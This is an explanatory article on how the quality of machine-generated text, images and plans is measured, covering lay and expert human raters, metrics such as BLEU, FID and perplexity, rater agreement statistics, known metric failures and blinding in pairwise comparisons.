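# Human evaluation of generated text, images and plans by lay and expert raters

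## How is the quality of generated output measured?

Human evaluation is the practice of asking people how good a piece of machine-generated work is, such as a translation, a short story, a picture or a house plan. The usual alternative is an automatic metric, a score that a program computes without a human judgment of the output, and many studies use both. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computers. About 95% of the papers reported automatic metrics. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over those years.

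Researchers use human raters, even though they are slow, expensive and disagree with each other, because many generation tasks have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduces a chatbot test that includes tasks with and without one. One question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), and a program can check that the answer is 0. Another asks for an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. A good post could follow one day on a volcano or tell a funny story about a missed ferry, and the two might not share a single sentence, so nobody can write down the correct post in advance. The test then asks the chatbot to rewrite its post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can check the first letters, but a person has to read the result to judge whether it is still engaging.

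In many tasks, a program can check only some aspects of quality. For example, it can verify that every bedroom in a floor plan has a window, but there is no formula for whether the house would be pleasant to live in.

### Forms of human judgment

On a rating scale, the rater gives each output a number. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), participants read translations or summaries one at a time and rated each text between pairs of opposite adjectives, on a 7-point scale from 0 to 6. They were told to disregard the content as far as they could and judge the language. They first rated a practice text, and anyone whose rating leaned toward the wrong adjective had to reconsider it. Scales are convenient because a new system can be evaluated without rating the earlier systems again, but two raters may give different numbers to texts they consider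 equally good.

A pairwise comparison avoids that problem. The rater sees two outputs for the same prompt or source text, usually with the systems' names hidden, and picks the better one. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of programs that write overviews of research, experts chose between two anonymous overviews of the same topic and could also state no preference. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs and twenty make 190.

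Raters can also rank several outputs. For *SurGE* (2025), another test of programs that write research overviews, doctoral researchers ranked four anonymous texts per topic, three by machines and one by a human. Each researcher ranked them separately for structure and content. Ranking four texts gives six pairwise results, so it is efficient if the rater can keep four long texts in mind at once.

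In error marking, raters identify individual errors instead of giving an overall verdict. The main scheme in translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters label each error with a type and a severity, and the score is calculated from these labels. Similar schemes exist for summaries, including one described in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) that separates misstatements of the source from inventions. A summary that turns a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor" misstates the source, while one that mentions a "President Sara" who does not appear in the source contains an invention. Error marking takes longer than the other forms and needs raters who can recognise errors, but it shows developers what went wrong, which a win rate does not.

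The form of judgment that raters are asked for affects the result. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that finer scales produce more variation between raters than yes-or-no labels, and that ratings and pairwise preferences capture related but distinct judgments. A system could therefore rank first under one form and second under another even if no one made a mistake.

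All of these forms judge the output itself. A study can instead measure whether the output helps people, for example whether readers of a summary answer questions faster. Such studies are much rarer. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 count in which about three quarters of published text-generation systems were evaluated only by judgments or scores of the text.

### Who does the rating

A lay rater has no training in the output's field, and a crowd worker is a lay rater hired through an online platform. An expert rater has professional training or practice in the field. For example, translators rate translations, architects rate floor plans, and dietitians rate meal plans.

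According to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), many tasks require raters only to have a command of the language, and drawing them from a wider population is better for those tasks. The survey also warns that people paid to complete a task online may want different things from a text than the product's users would. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) advises against using crowd workers for tasks that require domain knowledge, such as evaluating summaries of financial documents. It also notes that a bilingual expert can judge a translation against the original, while an expert who knows only the target language costs less but has to compare the translation with an existing human one.

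Experts are hard to recruit, so expert panels are small. In the papers on creative text that *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) covers, most raters were non-experts, and often the only requirement was knowing the language.

Graduate students fall between lay and expert raters, and studies use them as substitutes for either. Most of the 58 "expert-level" raters in Zheng and colleagues' study were graduate students. The "domain experts" in *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) were two senior doctoral researchers and one research scientist, all from artificial intelligence and neighbouring areas. They judged overviews of 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science, and did not have to verify every technical claim. The experts in *SurveyLens*, by contrast, held or were completing a doctorate in the discipline they judged. A doctoral student in biology is close to an expert rater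 when assessing an overview of biology, but is an educated lay rater when assessing a travel post, even if the paper uses the word "expert" for both. It is therefore worth checking who the "experts" were before relying on the word.

### Automatic metrics

The best-known metrics for text count words that an output shares with a reference, a human-made output for the same item. Researchers at IBM devised BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) for machine translation in 2001, and Yang and colleagues still found it in 81.5% of translation papers. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the program computes the precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. Without that rule, an output consisting of the word "the" seven times would score 7/7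 on single words against "the cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2/7. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP, because a very short output could otherwise reach high precision cheaply:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output in words.

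Suppose the reference reads "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and a system writes "the committee will meet again on Tuesday morning". Seven of the eight single words match, as do five of seven two-word runs, four of six three-word runs and three of five four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. The brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal, so the BLEU score is 0.71 even though the day is wrong. "The panel reconvenes Monday morning" has the right day but scores 0 because it shares no three-word run with the reference. In practice, the program pools the counts over a whole test set before taking the mean, which removes most of the zeros.

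ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, also counts the words that the output shares with a reference, but gives more weight to how much of the reference the output recovers. BERTScore instead compares numerical representations of the words, taken from a language model, so a synonym can count as a near match.

Pictures need another approach, since two good pictures of a bedroom may not have a single pixel in common. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced, compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, and the program reads off 2,048 numbers from one of the network's last layers. These numbers describe roughly what is in the picture. For each collection the program computes the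 mean of the numbers and their covariance, a table of how much they vary and how they vary together. It treats both collections as Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and takes the distance between them:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^(1/2))

Here m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated images, m′ and C′ are those for the real ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and 0 means that the means and covariances are equal. If the network yielded only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The second term worsens the score of a generator whose images are right on average but too similar to each other.

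Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each measurement of Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To test the metric, they damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily with the damage. FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it can't measure the quality of a single picture or whether the picture shows what the user asked for.

BLEU and FID are rule-based metrics because their formulas are fixed, even though FID uses a trained network to describe the images. A learned metric is a model trained to reproduce the scores people gave to past outputs, often with a reference as an additional input. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, one of the earliest was a simple statistical classifier for summaries in 2012, and later ones build on large pretrained language models. Yang and colleagues found that COMET, a learned metric for translation,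 has been the second most common metric in translation papers since 2022, after BLEU. Some learned metrics need no reference and estimate quality from the source and the output. The ratings used for training limit how well a learned metric can distinguish good output from bad, and a metric trained on crowd workers' ratings approximates those workers' preferences.

The newest family of methods uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs in place of a person. Zheng and colleagues, who named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge", tested three versions. The model can choose between two answers or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade an answer using a reference solution, which helps in mathematics. Because the models tended to favour whichever answer came first, the researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a win only if the same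 answer won both times.

According to Yang and colleagues, LLM judges appeared in under 1% of text-generation papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they were more common than human evaluation. Papers that used an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation too, so LLM judges have not simply replaced human raters. But only 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge compared its output with human judgments.

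### Agreement between raters

Human ratings need a check of their own, and the standard one is inter-rater agreement: how often raters give the same judgment. Suppose that two raters compare the same 100 pairs of outputs from systems A and B and pick the same winner in 70. Their raw agreement is 70%, which sounds decent until one considers that two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

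κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each answer. If both raters pick A half the time, they agree by chance on A in 0.5 × 0.5 of the pairs and on B in another 0.5 × 0.5, so pₑ is 0.50. Then κ = (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The raters have covered 40% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

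The same 70% agreement gives a much lower κ when both raters favor one option. If both pick A 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ drops to 0.06. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a strength or a flaw of κ. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes alternatives for such lopsided data and recommends reporting a confidence interval with any agreement figure.

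The treatment of ties also affects measured agreement between raters. In the chatbot test of Zheng and colleagues, two people agreed on 63% of first answers when a tie counted as a possible verdict, and on 81% when only votes for a winner counted. Random guessing would give 33% and 50%, respectively. Correcting for chance as κ does gives agreement of about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them.

Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and unordered answers. Krippendorff's alpha (α) takes any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and can respect the order of a scale. It starts from disagreement:

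α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

with Dₒ the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. On a 7-point scale, researchers can define disagreement as the squared difference between two ratings, so that a 5 against a 6 counts 1 and a 0 against a 6 counts 36. For the two raters above, who agree on 70 of 100 pairs and pick A half the time, α comes to 0.403. The small gap from κ arises because α pools the raters' choices and adjusts for sample size. For error marking, James describes another measure: treat one rater's marked passages as the answer key and compute how well the other rater's marks match them.

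Many papers describe ranges of κ with words such as "fair", "moderate" or "substantial". James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted, and they don't show why the raters disagreed.

Low agreement can come from carelessness, as some crowd workers rush through tasks to earn money faster. Conscientious raters can be inconsistent too. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two raters with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would agree with each other only about 75% of the time, so the 70% in the example may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

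The question put to raters may also be vague. If the instructions ask only which translation is better, and one is accurate but stiff while the other reads well but contains a small error, some raters will reward accuracy and others style. The prompt can be ambiguous too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted samples of disagreements between raters by cause, and in some of them the two outputs had answered different, equally valid readings of the request. Others reflected differences in taste, for instance about how an answer should be laid out.

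*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement between raters into noise, which comes from inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience. Researchers should remove the noise and record and analyse the signal. A low κ does not show which kind of disagreement caused it. Showing raters some of the same items again a week later helps to distinguish the two, because raters with settled tastes will mostly repeat their choices and careless raters will not.

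## Where do automatic metrics miss quality?

Most automatic metrics are substitutes for human ratings, so researchers test them against human ratings. They have people rate some outputs, compute the metric's scores for the same outputs, and measure how well the two agree. A common measure is Kendall's tau (τ), which goes through every pair and checks whether the metric and the raters put it in the same order:

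τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings give 0 on average. Nine translation systems form 36 pairs, so if the metric's ranking differs from the raters' on two pairs, τ is (34 − 2)/36 = 0.89.

Researchers can run this test on the scores of individual outputs, such as translations or pictures, or on each system's average score. The same metric often does well on system averages but badly on individual outputs.

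### Why a metric can rank systems and misjudge sentences

Suppose system A translates every sentence better than system B by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the metric's error on a single translation has a standard deviation of 20 points. On one sentence, the error in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 28 points, far larger than the 2-point advantage, so the metric scores the better translation higher only 53% of the time. Over 1,000 sentences, the errors mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.9 points, and the metric scores A higher 99% of the time.

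Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review that concluded that BLEU is useful for diagnosing translation systems during development, but not for judging single segments or for tasks other than translation. They also describe a study in which five crowd workers rated each of 100 news summaries. ROUGE scores did not correlate significantly with the workers' ratings of relevance, faithfulness to the source or either of two measures of language quality.

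Averaging removes only errors that vary at random from sentence to sentence. BLEU also makes errors that always have the same cause. Take the reference "the patient should take the tablets before breakfast every day" and three possible translations:

| Translation | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| the patient should take the tablets after breakfast every day | no | 0.66 |
| the patient should take the tablets every day before breakfast | yes | 0.64 |
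| each morning before eating the patient should take the tablets | yes | 0.54 |

The wrong translation differs from the reference in one word. The second translation uses exactly the same words as the reference, but moving "every day" breaks up more three-word sequences than the wrong word does. The looser paraphrase breaks up even more. A system that translates freely will lose points this way on many sentences, and a larger test set will only make its low rank look more certain.

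How well a metric ranks systems therefore depends on which systems are in the test, and results vary widely. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports that most metrics, including BLEU, ranked systems for Indian languages exactly as people did. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested translations of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and found almost no correlation between BLEU's ranking of the systems and the human ranking (τ below 0.1). All four metrics in that study were extremely weak on single passages.

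Some of the spread is probably chance. Every imperfect τ in the Indian-language translation and summary tests is 0.33 or −0.33, which is consistent with comparing only three systems, and a random ranking of three systems is completely right one time in six. Nine systems are better but still few, and *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that its correlations over nine systems are sensitive to noise, especially for metrics that need no reference. Their system averages covered only 3–6% of the scale, against about 12% for the human scores, so small fluctuations could change the ranking.

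### What learned metrics repaired

Learned metrics can detect paraphrases, which in many tests brings them closer to human judgment. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compared four metrics with human rankings of translations between Spanish and Esperanto. The learned metrics COMET and MetricX matched the human rankings far better than the word-matching metrics did, even without fine-tuning on Esperanto. For translations into Esperanto, BLEU's agreement with the human rankings was close to random.

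Learned metrics do not always agree with human raters more closely than metrics that match words or characters. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, the matching metrics came closer to the human ranking of systems. In the Indian-language study, xCOMET, a learned translation metric, ranked the translation systems perfectly but had a τ of −0.33 on summaries, a task it was not designed for.

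Most of these metrics also depend on the reference being right. Human references no longer reliably rank first when compared with translation systems, and Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, counted annotated errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. To test how reference errors affect metrics, they took 705 English segments with clean references in German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged the references in seven ways. They then scored the same translation against the clean reference and the damaged one. Native speakers who compared samples of the two references preferred the clean one in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties.

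Three of the eight metrics use only the source and the translation, so damage to the reference cannot affect their scores. For the other five, the table gives the percentage of segments for which the damaged reference produced the higher score. chrF counts matching runs of characters, and the last three are learned metrics.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | xCOMET | MetricX |
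|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fragments left untranslated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Replaced by a neighbouring segment | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Meaning negated | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Names swapped | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

In the bottom row, where the damaged reference contained a different person, place or organisation, chrF gave the translation a higher score in 98% of segments, and even the best learned metrics did so in about a quarter. This changed the rankings of nine systems, with chrF reversing 6 to 8 of the 36 pairs and xCOMET reversing 2 or 3.

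The 98% is hard to take at face value, though. Putting a wrong name into a reference should make it less similar to a correct translation, yet chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. In the paper's German example, the clean reference, about a device that runs for roughly four hours, contains no name. The damaged version adds the name "Weber" but also rewords and shortens most of the sentence. If such rewording was common, the damaged references may have been closer to the way translation systems write, and the names would explain only part of the result.

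Other parts of the study do not depend on the 98%. The learned metrics did worse when few names had changed than when many had. xCOMET scored the damaged version higher in 38% of segments at the lowest level of swapping and in 9% at the highest. Real references resemble the lowest level, since 87% of the segments with a name error had exactly one. Kim and colleagues also tested naturally occurring errors by scoring error-free German translations against a second human reference. chrF's correlation with expert error scores was weakly positive (0.14) where that reference was clean, but −0.16 where it was flawed. MetricX's correlation changed little, from 0.26 to 0.24.

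Learned metrics avoid many of the errors that come from matching surface forms, but they still overrate fluent sentences with one wrong detail. They also have a new weakness, which is that they can score a translation almost as high when the reference is in the wrong language. chrF drops sharply in this case because the reference shares almost no characters with the translation, but learned metrics build on multilingual models that represent the same meaning similarly in any language. On the shortest German segments, xCOMET's score was hardly lower with a reference in the wrong language than with one in the right language.

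Combining scores did not solve the name problem. Kim and colleagues took the lower of two xCOMET-type scores, one computed with the reference and one without. At the lowest level of swapping, this cut failures from 38% to 21%, but only by ignoring the reference in more than half the segments.

### What FID assumes

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of image features in two collections. These fully describe the features only if they follow a Gaussian distribution. If they don't, two very different collections can have a distance of zero. For example, suppose there is a single feature, and its value is −1 for half the images in a collection and +1 for the other half. That collection has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve, where most values are near 0.

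In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) used a two-dimensional example to show that FID's formula can miss a change in a distribution's shape. They started with four identical Gaussian clusters and moved them apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed, and the computed distance stayed at zero throughout. They then tested the Inception features of 30,000 real photographs, and three statistical tests rejected the Gaussian assumption. This is expected because the network was trained to sort images into 1,000 classes, so its features should cluster by class.

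The choice of network also affects what a metric misses. Inception-v3 was trained on about a million photographs, each with one prominent object, but people now ask for pictures of almost anything. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that a network trained for recognition learns to disregard texture and sharpness, because it must label a dog correctly even when the photograph is blurred. People care about both when they judge a picture.

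FID also needs large samples. The covariance table has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, about 4 million entries, and Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a stable result. With a single image there is no spread to measure, so its covariance is zero and the formula shrinks to

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C′)

where m is now the features of that one image. The second term is the same for every image, so the score depends only on how far the image is from the average of the real collection. An excellent photograph of something unusual would do badly, and the ideal picture would be one with perfectly average features.

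### FID against human judgment

The largest early test appears in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023). More than 1,000 paid participants saw single images, either real or from one of 41 generators, and judged whether each was real. A generator's images counted as more realistic the more often people mistook them for real. Across the 207,000 responses, diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, were the most realistic on three of the four datasets and tied for first on the fourth. The automatic metric FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that learns by trying to fool a second network.

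A real-or-fake test does not measure variety, so the diffusion models could have scored worse on FID because they produced too narrow a range of images. Stein and colleagues found that the mismatch came from Inception, the network FID uses to extract image features, rather than from differences in variety. On portraits, Inception's features depended mostly on parts of the image outside the face. When they replaced Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without class labels, and kept the rest of the formula, the ranking mostly matched people's judgments.

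Jayasumana and colleagues compared the image model Muse with a version whose refinement was stopped early, which made its pictures visibly worse. Three crowd workers compared the two pictures for each of 1,633 prompts. The full version won 92.5% of the comparisons and the early-stopped one 6.9%, but the early-stopped one had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40. The crowd workers compared only this pair, which was hardly a random choice, since FID was better for every early-stopped version measured. The result shows that FID can be badly wrong about a difference that almost everyone sees, but not how often that happens.

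The generators in both studies are old, but the problem persists. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, examined why extra refinement steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 worsen FID while improving each picture's score on ImageReward, a learned metric. About two thirds of the rise in FID came from a single direction in the feature space. With more steps, the pictures shifted toward simple compositions with one subject, whereas the real photographs in the comparison were more cluttered. Viewers might well prefer the simpler pictures, but the study did not test this.

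FID is no longer informative for the best image generators. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that a set of real photographs scores 1.68 when compared with the real photographs used for training. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, which is better than the real photographs, yet people can still easily tell their images from real ones. The researchers also trained a generator to minimise FID directly, and it scored 0.72. Versions they trained with newer networks in place of Inception had worse FID scores but produced better-looking images.

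### A word list with an excellent score

Generative perplexity measures text quality without a reference text. A fixed language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the generated text, given the tokens before it. If the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity is considered better, on the assumption that a language model assigns high probability to good text. Researchers use the metric mainly for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once and for which the usual perplexity test on human text is impractical.

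Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what is wrong with the theory. For texts of L tokens, the logarithm of the metric splits into two parts:

log(perplexity) = [H(G) + D(G‖R)] / L

H(G) is the entropy of the generator, which measures how varied its texts are, and D(G‖R) measures how far their distribution is from the scoring model's. A generator can therefore improve its score by producing less varied texts. It gets the best possible score by always writing the scoring model's single most likely text.

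Researchers usually guard against this by also reporting how varied the words are within each text. To defeat both measures, Franca and Tong built a generator called Periodic-400, which involves no training. It lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, starting with punctuation and words like "the", "to" and "of", and repeats the list until the text is long enough, so every output is the same. Its perplexity was 19.6, second best among 16 generators and close to the 17.1 of real web text, and its word variety was the highest of all.

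The list of common words came last in blinded pairwise comparisons judged by a large language model, Nemotron. Human raters weren't needed to establish that such a list is not an article. Franca and Tong recruited nine people to compare the trained generators with each other and with real text. Over 300 comparisons of 35-word openings, their ranking of the trained generators agreed fairly well with Nemotron's (rank correlation 0.67). Two of the generators even finished ahead of real text, but with only 41 to 49 comparisons per generator, such small gaps mean little.

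Human raters can also miss repetition, since someone who reads one good article can't know that the generator writes the same article every time. Metrics that compare whole collections of texts can detect this, and all of those in the study ranked Periodic-400 far behind every trained generator. CoBit-M, a trained generator, had the best perplexity of all, but these metrics showed that its outputs resembled each other much more than real articles do. Nemotron, which read one pair at a time, ranked CoBit-M third among the generators.

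### Where metrics are sound

A metric is often the only practical way for a developer to check whether last night's change helped. It costs little and, unlike raters, gives the same output the same score every time. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends FID and similar metrics as a reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical, though it also lists many of the flaws above. Resizing or compressing the images differently can noticeably change FID, so getting repeatable scores still requires some care.

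Metrics are also better at detecting obvious damage than at choosing between good outputs. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) compared a variant of FID with about 1.13 million human judgments of images distorted in 116 ways, such as blur, noise and faulty enlargement, and found a correlation of about 0.70. This is consistent with the failures above, because detecting blur is easier than choosing between two sharp pictures that differ in composition. In translation, some metrics have agreed with professional judgments more closely than crowd workers did.

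A program is usually better than a human rater at checking requirements that can be written as rules. It can check whether a summary is under 200 words, whether generated code passes its tests, or whether each room in a floor plan meets the legal minimum area. Its accuracy also doesn't drop over hundreds of items, as a tired rater's can.

Simple rules can check fewer requirements than it seems, and they are often wrong even about names in translations. Kim and colleagues tried several rules for identifying name errors among errors that human annotators had already marked. The rules used clues such as a capitalised word inside the marked passage or a name from the source that was missing from the translation. When the best rule flagged a name error, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 15% for the worst.

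## How is a blind pairwise comparison run and analysed?

In a blind pairwise comparison, raters choose between two outputs without knowing where either came from. Before voting starts, researchers have to decide which prompts to use, what to ask, who will answer and how to count the votes.

A small study of video scripts is a good worked example because its protocol is public in detail. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained two versions of a language model to write scripts from short requests. During training, another model scored each script against a list of criteria. The list stayed the same for the "fixed" version, while for the "adaptive" version, criteria that every current script fully met were replaced by new ones aimed at remaining flaws. Five doctoral students in computer science, who were lay raters of screenwriting, then compared the two versions on 60 requests.

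### Choosing prompts and outputs

The prompts should be a random sample of the tasks that the conclusion is about. Tian and colleagues had 596 test requests based on 93 videos of three types: 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action. They used a pseudo-random ranking to pick 20 videos of each type and one request per video, since requests from the same video would have partly repeated each other. The ranking did not use any earlier scores, so it could not favour requests on which the adaptive version did well.

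Each system should get one attempt per prompt, and that attempt goes into the study even if it is poor. If researchers pick the best of five attempts, the study measures their taste as well as the system. Luck in training can also affect the results. Tian and colleagues trained each version four times, but the students read scripts from only one of those runs per video type, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to a lucky run.

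When one side of the comparison is supposed to be human work, researchers have to check that people really produced it. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) compared crowd workers' answers to search queries with those of the language model GPT-4o, both based on the same 20 retrieved passages. They forbade the 34 writers to use language models, saved each draft every 300 milliseconds and replayed the writing process to look for pasted text or sudden jumps in length. Workers had to redo 86 answers that failed the checks, and the final collection contained 903 answers.

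### Hiding the source

Raters should not see system names, and both outputs should appear in the same font and layout. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) measured how authorship labels affect raters' choices. The study paired human texts with texts from three language models in three tasks: rewording a Wikipedia introduction, summarising a news article and arguing for a position. Some crowd workers saw the pairs without labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, so that the model's text was marked "Human Generated". Three workers judged each pair, with 600 pairs per task and condition, for a total of 16,200 judgments. The table gives the percentage of votes for the text a human actually wrote.

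| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8 | 64.8 | 31.6 |
| Summary | 45.0 | 60.8 | 23.5 |
| Argument | 48.9 | 63.7 | 31.6 |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the models' texts. With correct labels, they clearly preferred the human-written texts, so an unblinded study would have concluded that people beat these models at all three tasks. Swapping the labels on the same texts reversed that conclusion.

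Careful readers might be less swayed by the label. The study accepted workers with an approval rate as low as about 80%, and someone who skims two arguments of roughly 250 words each has little else to go on. In the unlabelled condition, workers had to guess which text was human-written before they stated a preference, and their guesses and preferences were statistically related, so it is safer to ask for the preference first.

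Labels also affect people who read only one text. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 adults for a study in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each participant read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, that a human or an AI had written it. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Ratings of those stories rose by a further 3% when readers believed a person had written them.

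With only three stories on each side, the preference for ChatGPT may partly reflect which stories the researchers chose. The evidence for the label effect is stronger, because the same stories appeared under both labels. The 3% change in ratings and the shifts of about 15 percentage points in Zhu and colleagues' study are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. When two texts are nearly equal in quality, a small change in how much people like one of them can change many choices between them.

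Berg, Raj and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that readers rated texts lower when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the texts were poems or prose, and whether the characters were humans, animals or aliens. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* calls it an open question whether this penalty will shrink or even reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

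Language models used as judges need blinding too. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a given style. They swapped some of the authorship labels. Both the people and the models showed a strong bias toward texts labelled as human-written, according to *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities.

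When both outputs come from AI systems, researchers still need to hide which system is which. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a job-related message and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page describing the model. The description was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

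Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a 7-point scale, against 4.79 for those who had read a deflated one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. GPT-5's scores for the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, not on the description. How much people changed their minds about the model was almost unrelated to how well they had done, and much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations.

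This is good evidence that a model's reputation affects people's impressions of it even after they have used it. It is weaker evidence about how much a name would shift a side-by-side choice, because Morabito and colleagues asked participants for general impressions of one model and never showed them two outputs together.

### When the output gives itself away

Hiding the label does not help if raters can recognise the source from the output. Some clues are easy to remove, such as a watermark, an opening line in which a chatbot refers to itself, or the asterisks that some models put around headings. Others are part of the writing. In Gienapp and colleagues' collection, people and GPT-4o followed the same instructions and aimed for the same length, but the model's answers varied less in length and drew on more of the retrieved passages (9.2 on average, against 6.3). They were also much harder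 to read, scoring at college level or above on a standard readability formula, while the human answers scored at high-school level.

How often raters identify the source of a text despite blinding depends on the text and the rater. In Zhu and colleagues' study, workers identified the human text about half the time for rewordings and arguments, no better than guessing, but 57% of the time for summaries. Sears and Weisberg asked about 900 people to judge whether stories were written by humans or by AI. Their answers were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another. The preprint *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, found that people who reported more expertise with AI did better, while those who reported more expertise in literature did not. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people who read short justifications of moral and everyday choices identified the source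 more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

Professional experience may matter more than self-reported expertise. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) found expert raters much more reliable than non-experts at telling AI stories from human ones. This makes the two groups' preferences hard to compare, because experts who prefer the human stories may be responding to quality, or they may have recognised the AI stories and marked them down.

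To estimate roughly how much a leak could matter, suppose that a rater's private guess has the same effect as a printed label, about 15 points in Zhu and colleagues' data. A correct guess then helps the human text by 15 points, and a wrong one hurts it by as much. If 75% of raters guess correctly, the human text's net gain is 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 15 = 7.5 points. If 57% do, it is about 2 points. A private guess probably has less effect than a printed label, so these figures are more likely too high than too low, but a leak of this size could still decide a close comparison.

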